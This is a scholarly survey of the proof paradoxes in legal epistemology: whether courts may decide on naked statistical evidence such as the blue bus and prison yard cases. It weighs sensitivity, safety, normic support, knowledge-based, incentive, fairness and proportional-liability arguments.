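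However, this makes the standard stricter than it looks. Suppose the 80 percent witness makes mistakes only because she sometimes cannot see the colour and has to guess. She must then see it 60 percent of the time and guess correctly in half of the remaining cases. If the fleets are equal, the probability that the bus's colour caused her report is 0.6, which is enough for a civil verdict. For a 70 percent witness, the same calculation gives 0.4, and the pedestrian would lose. Yet Enoch and colleagues take the law to accept witnesses who are right 70 percent of the time.

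### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues reject causal theories of knowledge and appeal instead to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the ticket had won, someone relying on the odds would still believe that it had lost, whereas the newspaper reader would have seen her number in print. If the bus had been Red's, Blue would still run 80 of the 100 buses, and a court that relied on this would still find against Blue. The witness who is 80 percent reliable would probably have reported a red bus, in which case the court would not have found against Blue.

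A DNA match also passes the sensitivity test. If the defendant had not committed the crime, the police would in all likelihood not have found his DNA at the scene. Sensitivity can therefore explain why courts that distrust base rates still convict on DNA, even though a match has no evidential value without a statistic about how rare the profile is.

There are counterexamples to the view that a verdict is acceptable if and only if it is sensitive. Blome-Tillmann describes Sarah, who walks past a stadium every Saturday on her way to watch the match in a pub. One day she sees people climbing in and joins them. The evidence against her is a photograph of her in the stadium and the fact that 70 percent of those present were gatecrashers. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The verdict against her is therefore sensitive, but it seems no more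 acceptable than a verdict against any other spectator. In Smith's opposite example, a witness truthfully testifies that the bus was blue, but she has a private grudge against the company and would have said so whatever she saw. A verdict based on her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that didn't know about the grudge would be right to accept her testimony.

Enoch and Spectre reply in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law* (2019) that the comparison in Sarah's case changes too much. They ask whether the court would have acquitted if the defendant had been innocent but there had still been a crime and a trial, with nearly everything else the same. If Sarah is still in the stadium and still on trial, the verdict against her is insensitive after all. That seems a natural way to read the question, but the definition of sensitivity does not specify what to keep the same. Enoch and Spectre decide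 partly by asking which choice would explain the suspicion of statistics in every case.

The witness with a grudge needs a different answer. Enoch and colleagues accept that bad testimony can be insensitive. They claim only that good testimony is sensitive, while even good statistical evidence is not. Enoch and Spectre add that a single counterexample cannot refute a generalisation of this kind, just as one healthy smoker does not refute the claim that smoking causes cancer.

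Smith objects that a standard of proof has to be something a court can apply, and a court sees the evidence but not the witness's secret intentions. If two courts have equivalent evidence against two defendants, they should reach the same verdict, even if one of the witnesses was ready to lie. Worse, a court would often have to know who was responsible before it could tell whether the evidence was sensitive. If the bus was in fact Red's, then the claim against Blue is false and the witness made it anyway, so her testimony fails the test, as does the evidence behind any false verdict. The idea therefore works better as an explanation of people's suspicion than as a rule for judges, and Enoch and his co-authors do not offer it as one.

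### Safety

A belief can also fall short of knowledge because it could too easily have been wrong. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time forms a true belief, but she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes later. Philosophers call a belief safe if it is true in all the situations close to the actual one where the person still holds it. Duncan Pritchard applies this idea to trials. In a passage that Krauss quotes in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (2020), he says that courts should exclude high risks of wrongful conviction, "where risk is understood modally rather than probabilistically". A risk is high in the modal sense when little would have to change for the error to happen, however improbable the error is.

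On this account, the lottery belief is unsafe because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. A verdict against Blue based on its share of the buses is also unsafe, because a small change in the traffic could have put a Red bus at that spot. More would have to change for a good witness to be wrong. She would have to be lying, for instance, or the light would have to be much worse.

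Safety avoids one well-known problem for sensitivity. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes a man who drops a rubbish bag down a chute and, a moment later, believes that it has reached the basement. He would still believe this if the bag had snagged, so his belief is insensitive. But snags almost never happen, so his belief is safe, and he seems to know where the bag is. The legal scholar Michael Pardo used examples modelled on this one to argue that the law should be concerned with safety rather than sensitivity. In one, a video shows a man dropping a toxic container down a pipe that leads to a lake. The pipe has a small hook that could have caught the container, though only with great difficulty.

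Safety has more trouble with the witness who is right 80 percent of the time. If she is wrong one time in five, the situations in which she is wrong do not seem remote. A defender of safety can answer that closeness depends on how much would have to change, not on how often something happens. But if she makes mistakes because the street is dim, and it was dim that night, very little would have to change for her to be wrong. Safety therefore separates the fleet figures more clearly from excellent testimony than from the 80 percent reliable testimony that makes the two bus cases equally probable.

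False verdicts are again a difficulty. Ross points out that, on the usual definition of safety, what actually happens always counts as a close possibility, so a false verdict is never safe. He leaves open whether this is a fault, but it seems to be one. If several convincing eyewitnesses agree and nothing contradicts them, a jury should believe them, and it breaks no rule if they all turn out to be mistaken. Enoch and Spectre have a further doubt. If safety is attractive because safe methods are reliable, a court might as well require reliability directly, and statistics can be extremely reliable.

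### Normic support

Smith's own proposal depends only on the evidence before the court. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. Smith builds on the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's remark that it would be improbable, but not abnormal, for a particular lottery ticket to win, since some ticket has to. But if a newspaper printed the wrong winning number, something must have gone wrong there.

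The two bus cases differ in the same way. If Blue runs 80 percent of the buses but the one involved turns out to have been Red's, that needs no special explanation. If a witness said the bus was blue and it was Red's, there must be some explanation for her error, such as that she lied, misremembered or saw badly. In his Oxford University Press essay, Smith says that testimony cannot "just so happen" to be wrong. He proposes that courts find against a defendant only when the evidence normically supports the claim.

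On this account, testimony supports its claim even if the claim is false or the witness has a grudge that nobody has discovered. Smith thinks the account also fits the Hertz case, because a Hertz logo on a truck normally supports Hertz's ownership, and still does after someone works out that the logo correctly identifies the owner 90 percent of the time. Similarly, a witness's testimony does not become a mere statistic when testing shows that she is right 80 percent of the time. Smith would still keep probability thresholds. If many things could have distorted a witness's memory and one of them probably did, her error would still need an explanation, but it would be wrong to convict on her word.

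The difference may be less sharp than he suggests. A crash involving a Red bus has an explanation too, perhaps that the driver was tired. So he has to claim that a wrong report needs more explaining than a right one, while a Red crash needs no more explaining than a Blue one. But once tests have shown that the witness is wrong one time in five, some people may feel that her next mistake needs no more explaining than the next Red crash. Enoch and colleagues complain that the idea of calling for an explanation is about as mysterious as the distinction it is meant to explain.

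DNA evidence is the most important counterexample. In a cold hit, police compare a DNA profile from the crime scene with a database and find a match with someone who has no other known connection to the crime. That person may be innocent and match by chance, and Smith concedes that such a coincidence needs no special explanation. His standard would therefore block a conviction on a cold hit alone, however improbable a chance match is, although several American courts have upheld such convictions. Smith does not conclude that the courts are wrong, and he accepts that one could reject his standard because of this conflict. According to Ross, the philosopher Marcello Di Bello worries that fingerprints would also fail the standard.

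In *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (2020), Ross raises a related problem by adding statistics to the blue bus case. Blue runs 75 percent of the buses and Red runs 25 percent. The bus left marks from a brand of tyre used on 90 percent of Blue's buses and only 5 percent of Red's. Police also find a hubcap of a type fitted to 96 percent of Blue's buses and 2 percent of Red's. If the two features are independent within each fleet, Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds of 3 to 1 by 18 and then by 48, giving odds of 2,592 to 1 that the bus was Blue's. Ross finds it very hard to believe that a court should still deny the victim compensation, and he argues that none of the main theories can easily explain why this case is different from the original.

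The example seems to be a problem for normic support, because some Red buses have those tyres and some have those hubcaps. It is less of a problem for Thomson or for Enoch and his co-authors, because the marks and the hubcap are results of the accident, like the tyre tracks in Wells's study, and a Red bus would probably have left different ones.

### Relevant alternatives and knowledge itself

According to Ross, Georgi Gardiner holds that a claim is proved when the evidence rules out the relevant alternatives, the "error possibilities that cannot be properly ignored". A more demanding standard of proof makes more possibilities relevant. In the blue bus case, the possibility that one of Red's 20 buses hit the pedestrian is plainly relevant, and the fleet figures do nothing to exclude it. If anything, they draw attention to it. A witness who says the bus was blue does address that possibility,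 and a civil court can properly ignore the possibility that she hallucinated unless there is some reason to suspect it.

But the court knows that the witness is right only 80 percent of the time, and it is hard to see why it may ignore the possibility that she is wrong here. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi point out in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence* (2026) that evidence hardly ever excludes an alternative completely, so ruling out must come in degrees. If the degrees are probabilities, the testimony and the fleet figures rule out Red equally well, since both leave it with a probability of 0.2. Gardiner's account therefore needs some other way to measure the degrees.

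DNA evidence raises the same question. Defenders of the account can accept a cold hit if a court may ignore a one-in-a-billion coincidence. But then they have to explain why a court may not also ignore the one innocent man in an imaginary yard of a billion prisoners. Perhaps they could answer that the innocent prisoner certainly exists, while a second person with the same DNA profile may not.

Sarah Moss, who also uses relevant alternatives, makes knowledge itself the standard. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), she argues that criminal defendants have a right to be convicted "on the basis of nothing less than knowledge", and that statistical evidence alone does not provide the right kind of knowledge. Her standard has the advantage that the lottery intuition applies directly. If nobody can know from the odds that a ticket has lost, a jury cannot know from the odds that a particular prisoner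 is guilty.

Timothy Williamson's theory of evidence suggests that the two bus cases are not equally probable. He holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. If she learns from a witness that the bus was blue, that fact becomes part of her evidence, so its probability is then 1. Smith doubts that this can help a court. Legal rules settle what counts as evidence at a trial, and the court's evidence is the testimony, not the fact it reports. It is also doubtful that anyone could gain knowledge from a witness they know to be wrong one time in five.

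Knowledge is a demanding standard for verdicts. No mistaken verdict could meet it, because nobody can know something false, and some true verdicts would fail too. Smith recalls an example by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a walker sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the meadow. There is a real one, hidden behind a hill, so the belief is justified and true, but the walker does not know that a sheep is there. A court misled by similar evidence, but right by accident, would also lack knowledge, even though it had done its job properly. Smith concludes that a good verdict corresponds to justified belief rather than knowledge.

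According to Ross, even Blome-Tillmann, who defends a knowledge-based theory, agrees that courts cannot be expected to know in every case. A weaker version would require only that the evidence make it probable enough that the court knows. Evidence of fleet sizes would still fail this test, because it offers no chance of knowledge. But this version is Thomson's solution with knowledge in place of a guarantee, and it too may exclude witnesses whom courts accept.

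### Why should a court care?

Even if one of these accounts is right and naked statistical evidence cannot give knowledge, it does not follow that a court should refuse to act on it. Enoch and colleagues ask parents to choose the criminal courts under which their children will live. System A convicts only on evidence that meets some epistemic standard, such as sensitivity. System B has no such requirement but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism. Krauss similarly doubts that anyone who might be wrongly convicted would care more about risk in Pritchard's sense than about how often courts make mistakes. He adds that errors also harm the victims of crimes and accidents. If 100 pedestrians brought the blue bus case in the same circumstances, a court that always refused to hold Blue liable would be wrong about 80 times, and one that always found against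 Blue would be wrong about 20 times.

Enoch and Spectre admit that they cannot prove that a system open to statistics would be more accurate in all possible circumstances, but they think it often would be. They also think that those who want an epistemic standard must be ready to defend it even when it makes the system less accurate. Enoch and his co-authors defend the law's reluctance to rely on statistics because it gives people incentives to obey the law, not because knowledge is valuable. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later reply to Moss, repeats this defense and cites the legal scholar Ronald Allen's claim that the word "knowledge" is missing from large parts of legal doctrine.

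One answer is that the conflict with accuracy is sometimes an illusion. Di Bello and colleagues argue that a defendant's membership in a group with a high rate of some type of crime may make it more likely that he has committed a crime of that type, but its bearing on the crime in question is unknown, so a court that excludes this evidence gives up little or no accuracy. They also think that the sensitivity, normic support and relevant alternatives accounts presuppose evidence tied to a particular time and place. For example, if a man's fingerprints are on a weapon and he is innocent, we want an explanation because we had assumed that he touched it during the crime, whereas profile evidence involves no such assumption.

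This brings the later theories back to something like Thomson's causal connection, with the advantage that no one has to accept more errors. But Di Bello and colleagues set aside the prisoner and gatecrasher cases, because being in the yard or the stadium is not the kind of stable trait that makes up a profile. Their argument does not easily extend to the blue bus case either. If the two companies' buses are equally prone to accidents, the fleet sizes are relevant to this particular crash, and a court that ignores them loses accuracy.

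Toxic tort cases also challenge the epistemic accounts. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient for liability in these cases but reject it in others. If a verdict always required knowledge, or sensitivity, these awards would all be improper. One could reply that such claimants often have no other way to prove what made them ill, and that leaving them all uncompensated would be worse. But that reply concedes that other considerations can outweigh the epistemic standard, and the pedestrian has no other way to prove her case either.

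Thomson would say that courts owe a defendant more than accuracy, because they must also not impose a deserved penalty unjustly. Her example of a jury that tosses a coin supports this, but it does not show that a jury needs a guarantee. The coin-tossers could not agree on the weight of the evidence and did not believe they had good reason to think the defendant guilty, whereas Tice's jury did have good reason. Her comparison with Alfred gives her more support. Alfred should not say "I know" when Bert will suffer if he is wrong, and a jury that says "guilty" imposes a far greater harm than the loss of a ticket. Even so, Alfred could have avoided the complaint by telling Bert the odds, and one might think that a court need only be equally frank about its reasons.

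A more promising answer, which Enoch and colleagues consider, is that people may blame someone only for what they know he did, and that a court should make certain findings only if the corresponding blame would be appropriate. Accuracy would then not be all that matters, because a conviction does more than predict that the defendant is probably guilty. Enoch and colleagues leave it to others to explain which findings this covers and why blame should require knowledge. Di Bello and colleagues describe a case that makes the idea attractive. A man who has just been robbed sees two people nearby and, with no other evidence, treats one as the robber because of that person's ethnic background. They call the victim's judgment of culpability unwarranted even if the crime statistics behind it are correct.

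If knowledge matters because of blame, the argument is strongest for criminal convictions. It is weaker when a court only decides who pays for an accident, since a bus company can pay damages without people thinking much worse of it. The prisoner in the yard could then object to being convicted on a 0.96 probability of guilt, while Blue would have much less reason to object to paying damages on a 0.8 probability that its bus caused the accident.

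## Should courts sometimes decide on statistics alone?

The simplest argument for letting the pedestrian win is that it leads to fewer errors. Over 100 accidents, courts would be wrong 20 times if they always held Blue liable and 80 times if they never did. No rule based only on the fleet sizes can be expected to make fewer than 20 errors. For example, if courts matched the fleet sizes by blaming Blue in 80 randomly selected cases and Red in the other 20, they would on average be right about Blue 64 times and about Red 4 times, and wrong 32 times.

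The same reasoning supports the civil threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a threshold of 0.5 minimizes expected errors, whatever mixture of strong and weak cases comes to trial. Shaviro adds that accuracy matters morally even if it doesn't affect future conduct, because one party has a right that would prevail if the court knew all the facts.

Counting errors also favours conviction in the prison yard. Convicting all 25 prisoners produces one error, and acquitting them all produces 24. Even if a wrongful conviction is nineteen times as regrettable as a wrongful acquittal, convicting everyone still has the lower weighted total, 19 against 24. Many people who would accept this arithmetic for buses will not accept it here.

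### How far the defenders go

Few philosophers argue that the suspicion of statistics is simply a mistake, a strategy Adams (2023) calls "rarely pursued" in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*. Most of those who do argue this don't go so far as to say that courts may decide on statistics alone in every kind of case.

Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defend legal probabilism in *Legal Probabilism: A Qualified Defence* (2019). They suggest that verdicts based on naked statistics may pose no problem in principle, though this leaves room for practical objections, and that our reactions to invented cases may not carry over to realistic ones. They also allow the threshold for proof to vary with the harms and benefits at stake in each case. In *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, Urbaniak (2017) reports that most legal scholars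 sympathetic to probabilism now hold only that degrees of conviction should obey probability theory, and not the older view that guilt is proved above a fixed threshold.

In *The disvalue of knowledge*, David Papineau (2019) argues that the concept of knowledge is a relic of a bygone age and that concern with it distorts how criminal courts use statistics. If he is right, the lottery intuition gives courts no reason to refuse a statistic, though they may have other reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge.

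Krauss reaches the broadest conclusion, that statistics can be enough on their own in both civil and criminal trials. He starts from a presumption that courts should give all relevant evidence its due and argues that the epistemic objections do not overcome it. However, he sets aside most of the policy objections, including the one about incentives, because some need empirical study and all involve trade-offs. One of his examples is Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), in which the US Supreme Court let workers at a meat processing plant use average times for putting on protective gear to show that they were underpaid. The employer's identity was never in doubt, so the case gives limited support to a verdict against Blue.

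Lewis Ross has challenged the hostility to statistics in criminal and civil law. In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2019), he argues against the usual appeal to rules for individual inquirers. In his 2020 discussion of combined statistics, he finds it hard to accept that a jury could not convict a recaptured prisoner from the yard whose DNA matches a knife left at the scene. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, he focuses on civil law and the injured party. He defines an epistemic gap as a case in which someone has wrongfully caused harm, the court can identify the group of possible culprits, and the victim cannot get ordinary evidence about which of them did it. Under a rule against naked statistics, every such victim loses. Ross concludes that courts should weigh that injustice against the injustice to defendants, but he does not conclude that statistics should always be enough.

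He supports this with a case in which one company runs the only regular service on the route and 1 in 10,000 passing buses belongs to a private owner. The evidence against this company is no more sensitive or safe than the evidence against Blue, yet many people would probably hold the company liable. Ross cites a 1996 experiment by Edward Wright and colleagues in which the Wells effect was largely absent at probabilities of 99.9 percent. This suggests that the reluctance depends partly on how high the probability is, although it does not show that 80 percent is enough.

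Some support comes from Mostyn, an English judge. Hunt and Mostyn (2022) argue that the laws of probability help courts avoid contradictory findings of fact. They defend the probabilistic reasoning in two family court judgments against criticism by the Court of Appeal. But they do not claim that such reasoning is sufficient, or even necessary, for good fact-finding.

### Would anyone still have a reason to obey?

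Enoch and colleagues think the law has a practical reason to distrust statistics, even though it should not care about knowledge. They adapt an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about character evidence. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If 98 percent of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts rely on that figure, he will lose in court even if he buys a ticket. If gatecrashers are rare, the figure will help clear him even if he climbs. His choice hardly changes the percentage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives him little reason to buy a ticket.

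The law's deterrent effect on John is roughly:

penalty × (chance of punishment if he climbs − chance of punishment if he pays)

If a court relies on a witness who is right 80 percent of the time, a guilty defendant has a 0.8 chance of being found liable and an innocent one has a 0.2 chance, a difference of 0.6. If the court relies on a head count, the difference is practically zero. In Cohen's rodeo, where the organisers sue spectators for the price of admission, a spectator who pays at the gate pays twice and one who climbs the fence pays once. This is closely connected with sensitivity, because a verdict that would have been the same had the defendant been innocent gives him no reason to be innocent.

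According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Dahlman similarly argued in 2020 that verdicts based on naked statistics add no incentive to act lawfully, because they do not distinguish between lawful and unlawful behaviour. This could be a serious fault even in a system that made few errors. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) point out in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law* that a legal system could reliably penalise the right people and still be bad if it encouraged bad behaviour.

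But refusing to use the statistic does not help John either. If there is no other evidence, a court that ignores the head count will never punish him, whether he climbs or pays, so the difference in brackets is again zero. The objection is stronger when other evidence could exist. Organisers who can win with a head count have less reason to take measures that would make John's choice matter, such as issuing tickets or watching the fence. Enoch and colleagues accept that the effect varies. For instance, John might keep his ticket as proof, or a camera might film him on the fence. For some crimes, if the person considering the crime decides against it, there will also be no crime and so no trial.

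The bus companies are roughly in that last position. Blue saves the full damages whenever its drivers avoid an accident by taking more care, so it has a strong incentive to be careful even if courts always find against it. Red has no such incentive, because it never pays for the 20 accidents it causes. This is a defect, but dismissing every case would be worse, since neither company would then pay for anything.

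If the largest company must pay for every accident, Blue pays for all 100 while it runs 80 buses, but would pay for none if Red became the larger company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner worried that such verdicts would create a perverse incentive against large companies.

Ross thinks incentives often favour using statistics. In some of the British asbestos cases, the employer had refused to provide showers for workers caked in dust. If courts insist on proof of whose dust caused a disease, and nobody can ever provide it, employers have no legal reason to install the showers and may even benefit from leaving the cause obscure.

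### Missing evidence and the weight of evidence

A court may also wonder, as Posner did, why the pedestrian has brought no evidence except the fleet sizes. She may not have bothered to investigate, or she may have found out that the bus was Red's and kept quiet. The second possibility matters only if she has something to gain by suing the wrong company.

Suppose that Red is bankrupt, and that half of all injured pedestrians discover which company's bus hit them. Of the 80 people hit by Blue's buses, 40 present what they discovered in court and 40 have only the fleet sizes as evidence. All 20 people hit by Red's buses sue Blue using the fleet sizes, although ten of them know that Red was responsible. Of the 60 people who offer only the fleet sizes, 40 were hit by Blue's buses, so the probability that Blue was responsible is 0.67 instead of 0.8. If more than three quarters of pedestrians discover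 which company's bus hit them, this probability falls below 0.5. But if Red can pay, those who discover that Red was responsible will sue Red. The people relying on the fleet sizes are then 40 hit by Blue's buses and ten hit by Red's, so the probability is 0.8 again.

This argument is entirely probabilistic, so legal probabilists can accept it. The law professor David Kaye made a version of it in 1979, arguing that fact-finders should lower the probability of liability if the evidence is suspiciously thin. But it does not apply when everyone knows there is nothing more to find. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the rodeo organisers and the prosecutor in the prison case are not at fault for the lack of evidence, which is built into the examples. Sometimes the defendant is at fault. Ross points out that a bus company could fit its vehicles with trackers at little cost, and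 argues that a company that chooses not to should bear part of the loss when nobody can tell whose bus was involved.

Thin evidence might be a problem even if nobody has hidden anything. The weight of evidence here means how complete it is, not how strongly it favours one side. (Some statisticians use the same phrase for the logarithm of the odds.) Urbaniak compares a coin that someone knows to be fair with a coin she knows nothing about. She may assign heads a probability of one half in both cases, but she has much more evidence about the first coin. New evidence normally adds weight, but it may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged.

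The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* discusses the completeness of evidence separately from its probative value and sufficiency. The legal scholar Dale Nance would make completeness a condition of proof, so that a court should have all the evidence one would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation. Under Urbaniak's formal test, evidence is missing if a party's story, together with what the court already has, makes it strongly plausible that some further item would be available, but it is not. A drunk-driving charge without a breathalyser result is an example.

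A separate minimum for weight would explain why a court might reject a claim with a probability of 0.8. It is less clear that such a minimum would distinguish evidence about fleet sizes from testimony. A common idea is that a verdict should be resilient, meaning that further evidence should not easily overturn it. If a witness who is right 80 percent of the time reports a red bus, the probability based on the fleet sizes drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The drop would be the same if the original 0.8 came from one equally reliable witness and two fleets of equal size.

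Another proposal, from Lazic (2026) in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, is to discount incomplete evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power c between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for complete evidence. Lazic also allows courts to treat base rates as part of the evidence, in which case the fleets would give a ratio of 4. With c at 0.5, this becomes 2, and the probability that the bus was Blue's falls to 0.67. Any c above zero keeps the ratio above 1. If the court started from even odds, Blue would still lose by the civil standard, so a discount of this kind cannot justify dismissing the claim.

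A different weakness, which Steele and Colyvan point out in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, is that the probability in such cases comes almost entirely from a single statistical model. If the pedestrian was hit after midnight and nobody knows whether the fleets run in the same proportions then, the figure of 0.8 does not reflect that uncertainty. This weakness is a good reason for a court to ask for more evidence when more is available, but it is no reason to refuse to decide on the statistics alone in the fully stipulated blue bus case, where the model is known to be right.

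### Who bears the risk of error?

Even a rule with few errors can distribute them unfairly. If courts go by the fleet sizes, Blue loses all 20 cases in which Red caused the accident, while Red loses none of the 80 that Blue caused. With two equal fleets and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time, each company would face the same 20 percent risk of losing when innocent.

Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil developed this objection for criminal trials in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (2020). They argue that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on similar charges. They think using evidence that someone fits a profile associated with crime violates this right, even if the correlation is accurate and the jury is unprejudiced.

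Bayes' rule shows how much the risk of wrongful conviction could differ between innocent people from different groups. Suppose a court convicts when the odds of guilt reach 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. It uses group crime rates to set prior odds of 1 to 10 for one defendant and 1 to 100 for another. To convict, the court then needs the remaining evidence to have a likelihood ratio of at least 190 for the first defendant and 1,900 for the second. The chance that the evidence against an innocent person has a likelihood ratio of k or more is at most 1/k. If both defendants are innocent, the risk of conviction is therefore at most 1 in 190 for the first and 1 in 1,900 for the second.

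One reply is that ordinary evidence spreads risk unevenly too. Innocent people who live near a crime or resemble the culprit are more likely to face a mistaken witness. Di Bello and O'Neil answer that eyewitness, trace and motive evidence does not violate the right they have in mind. For them, the relevant risk is the one people face before anyone knows how the evidence will turn out, and a witness could in principle mistake anyone for the culprit. This answer is plausible if mistakes are random, but less so for someone who is often mistaken for other people.

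Krauss replies more generally that arguments about fairness focus on defendants and neglect victims. If excluding group rates makes verdicts less accurate, someone has to bear the additional errors. This reply seems strong enough when the defendant is a bus company. Blue's higher risk comes from running more buses, which also bring in more fares, and the company can insure against the cost. But an innocent member of a group with a high crime rate gets nothing in return for the added risk of prison.

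### Paying in proportion

The rodeo is the clearest example of what can go wrong when a court turns a probability into an all-or-nothing verdict. If admission costs a dollar and the organisers win against every spectator, as Cohen feared, they collect $1,000 although the gatecrashers owe only $501. These verdicts would be only slightly more accurate than dismissing every claim, with 499 errors instead of 501.

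One of the three responses Krauss considers is to accept the result, because a civil standard of more likely than not already tolerates many errors. Another is to point out that courts sometimes let prosecutors use the same evidence twice. In *Bradshaw v. Stumpf* (2005), a state tried two men for a murder on the same evidence although, by Krauss's account, the prosecutor knew that at most one was guilty. A federal appeals court later found no violation of their rights. These responses are weak, because they show at most that the problem also arises elsewhere.

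Krauss's remaining response is to make each person pay in proportion to the probability of liability, like the statistician in Schauer's example. If each spectator paid 50.1 cents, the organisers would receive exactly $501, but about $250 of that would come from people who had already paid at the gate. Climbing the fence would also still cost a dollar less than buying a ticket, so the incentive problem would remain.

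Of 100 accidents, Blue's buses cause 80 and Red's cause 20. The three rules have the following results for the bus companies, where one unit is the damages for one accident.

| Rule | Blue pays | Red pays | Pedestrians receive | Paid by the wrong company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue always pays in full | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Each pays its share of the fleet | 80 | 20 | 100 | 32 |

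Under proportional liability, each company pays the right total over time, but the wrong company pays more on average than it would under all-or-nothing verdicts. Red wrongly pays 20% of the damages when Blue's bus is responsible, and Blue wrongly pays 80% when Red's is. Someone who cares about what companies pay over time has reason to prefer proportional liability, while someone who thinks a court should do justice between the parties in each case may prefer all-or-nothing verdicts.

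Ross uses the same arithmetic, with fleet shares of 65 percent for Blue and 35 percent for Red, to argue that proportional liability is better than dismissal even for a single accident. Dismissal leaves the pedestrian with the whole loss. Under proportional liability, the wrong company bears 35 percent of the loss if Blue was responsible and 65 percent if Red was. Making Blue pay in full would put less of the loss on the wrong company on average, but all of it if Red was responsible.

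The best-known real example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Several companies had made diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The drug caused cancer in some of the women's daughters, which became known about thirty years later. The manufacturers had failed to test and advertise it responsibly, but the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed each company to be held liable in proportion to its share of the market. If 1,000 women each suffered a loss of $100,000, a company with a tenth of the market would pay each of them $10,000. It would pay $10 million in total, the same amount it would owe if the women could prove which 100 cases it had caused.

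The Sindell doctrine does not automatically apply to the blue bus case. As Ross acknowledges, every drug company in that litigation had been negligent, so the court risked only making a negligent company pay for harm it had not caused. In the bus case, one of the two companies has done nothing wrong. Ross replies that the companies may still have similar safety standards, and if so, their shares of the traffic reflect how much risk each imposes on pedestrians. A company with higher standards could present evidence of them and pay less.

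That last provision matters for incentives. If shares depended only on fleet size, Red would save just a fifth of the damages by preventing one of its own accidents. Red would have some reason to take care, which it wouldn't have if Blue always paid, but not enough.

Ross also relies on the British asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the source of the special rule for mesothelioma, Lord Bingham wrote that any injustice to the negligent employers was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". This supports Ross's moral argument better than his claim that the courts relied on naked statistics, since Mrs Costello's employer had to pay even though the statistics made it improbable that the factory had caused her illness.

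### Probability or plausibility?

Some legal scholars reject the terms of this debate. According to Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's relative plausibility theory, a court compares the two sides' explanations and asks whether one is enough better than the other to meet the applicable standard of proof. The court judges the explanations by how coherent and simple they are, how much of the evidence they cover and how well they fit background knowledge. Allen and Pardo object that the numbers probabilists need are "literally just made up by the decision maker".

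They also think their theory avoids the conjunction paradox. To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove several things, such as carelessness and causation. If two of them are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, each passes the civil threshold, but the probability that both are true is 0.49. The claimant could therefore win even though her case as a whole is probably false.

Lazic argues that relative plausibility theory and probability theory are compatible, because the first describes the task of a trial and the second describes a way of carrying it out. Similarly, if a computer's task is to sort a list of numbers, showing that one sorting procedure is poor does not show that the computer is doing something other than sorting. He relies on the physicist Richard Cox's theorem that degrees of plausibility can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability if they meet certain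 consistency conditions, such as not depending on the order in which someone considers the evidence. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds.

His treatment of the conjunction paradox is less convincing. He multiplies the odds for the two elements, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, and gets about 5.4 to 1 in the claimant's favour. But this compares the probability that both elements are true with the probability that both are false, and leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true, in which case the defendant should also win.

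Allen and Pardo could accept Cox's theorem and still disagree with Lazic's conclusion. They present their theory as an account of what fact-finders do, and real jurors may not meet the theorem's consistency conditions. Lazic says his account describes how people ought to reason. If he is right about how they ought to reason, relative plausibility gives the court no independent reason to reject the fleet sizes, since the posterior odds against Blue are 4 to 1.

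Under a related proposal, courts would still use probability but consider only the likelihood ratio. The legal scholars Edward Cheng and Sean Sullivan argue that naked statistics have a ratio of 1, because the claimant could present them whatever the defendant had done. Blue runs 80 buses whether or not one of them hit the pedestrian. Dahlman replies that, on plausible assumptions, the ratio can be well above 1. The proposal also ignores prior odds. In the town with 85 blue taxis and 15 green ones, a witness's report of a green taxi has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a court that considered only this ratio would hold the green company liable even though the taxi was probably blue.

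Relative plausibility theory seems to favour a spectator sued by the rodeo organisers, because a head count does not explain how that person got in. Urbaniak imagines a stubborn philosopher who answers that "he climbed the fence" is a theory of what happened, and a more plausible one than "he paid". The blue bus case raises the same difficulty. A Blue bus and a Red bus would explain the pedestrian's injuries equally well, so the court has to decide whether the size of Blue's fleet can make one explanation more plausible. If it can, Blue loses. Otherwise the explanations are tied, and the pedestrian loses because she has the burden of proof.

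## What does a group's rate say about one member?

One person can have several defensible base rates. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) shows this with a student called Karl, whose tutor wants to know how likely he is to fail tomorrow's statistics exam. Suppose, with invented figures, that Karl fails 5 percent of his exams in other subjects, while 40 percent of all students fail statistics. Students can resit as often as they like, and Karl would fail 20 percent of a long series of attempts at this exam. Each figure is the rate in a class to which tomorrow's exam belongs. The class of Karl's attempts at statistics looks like the best one because it lies inside the other two, but it is empty before his first attempt.

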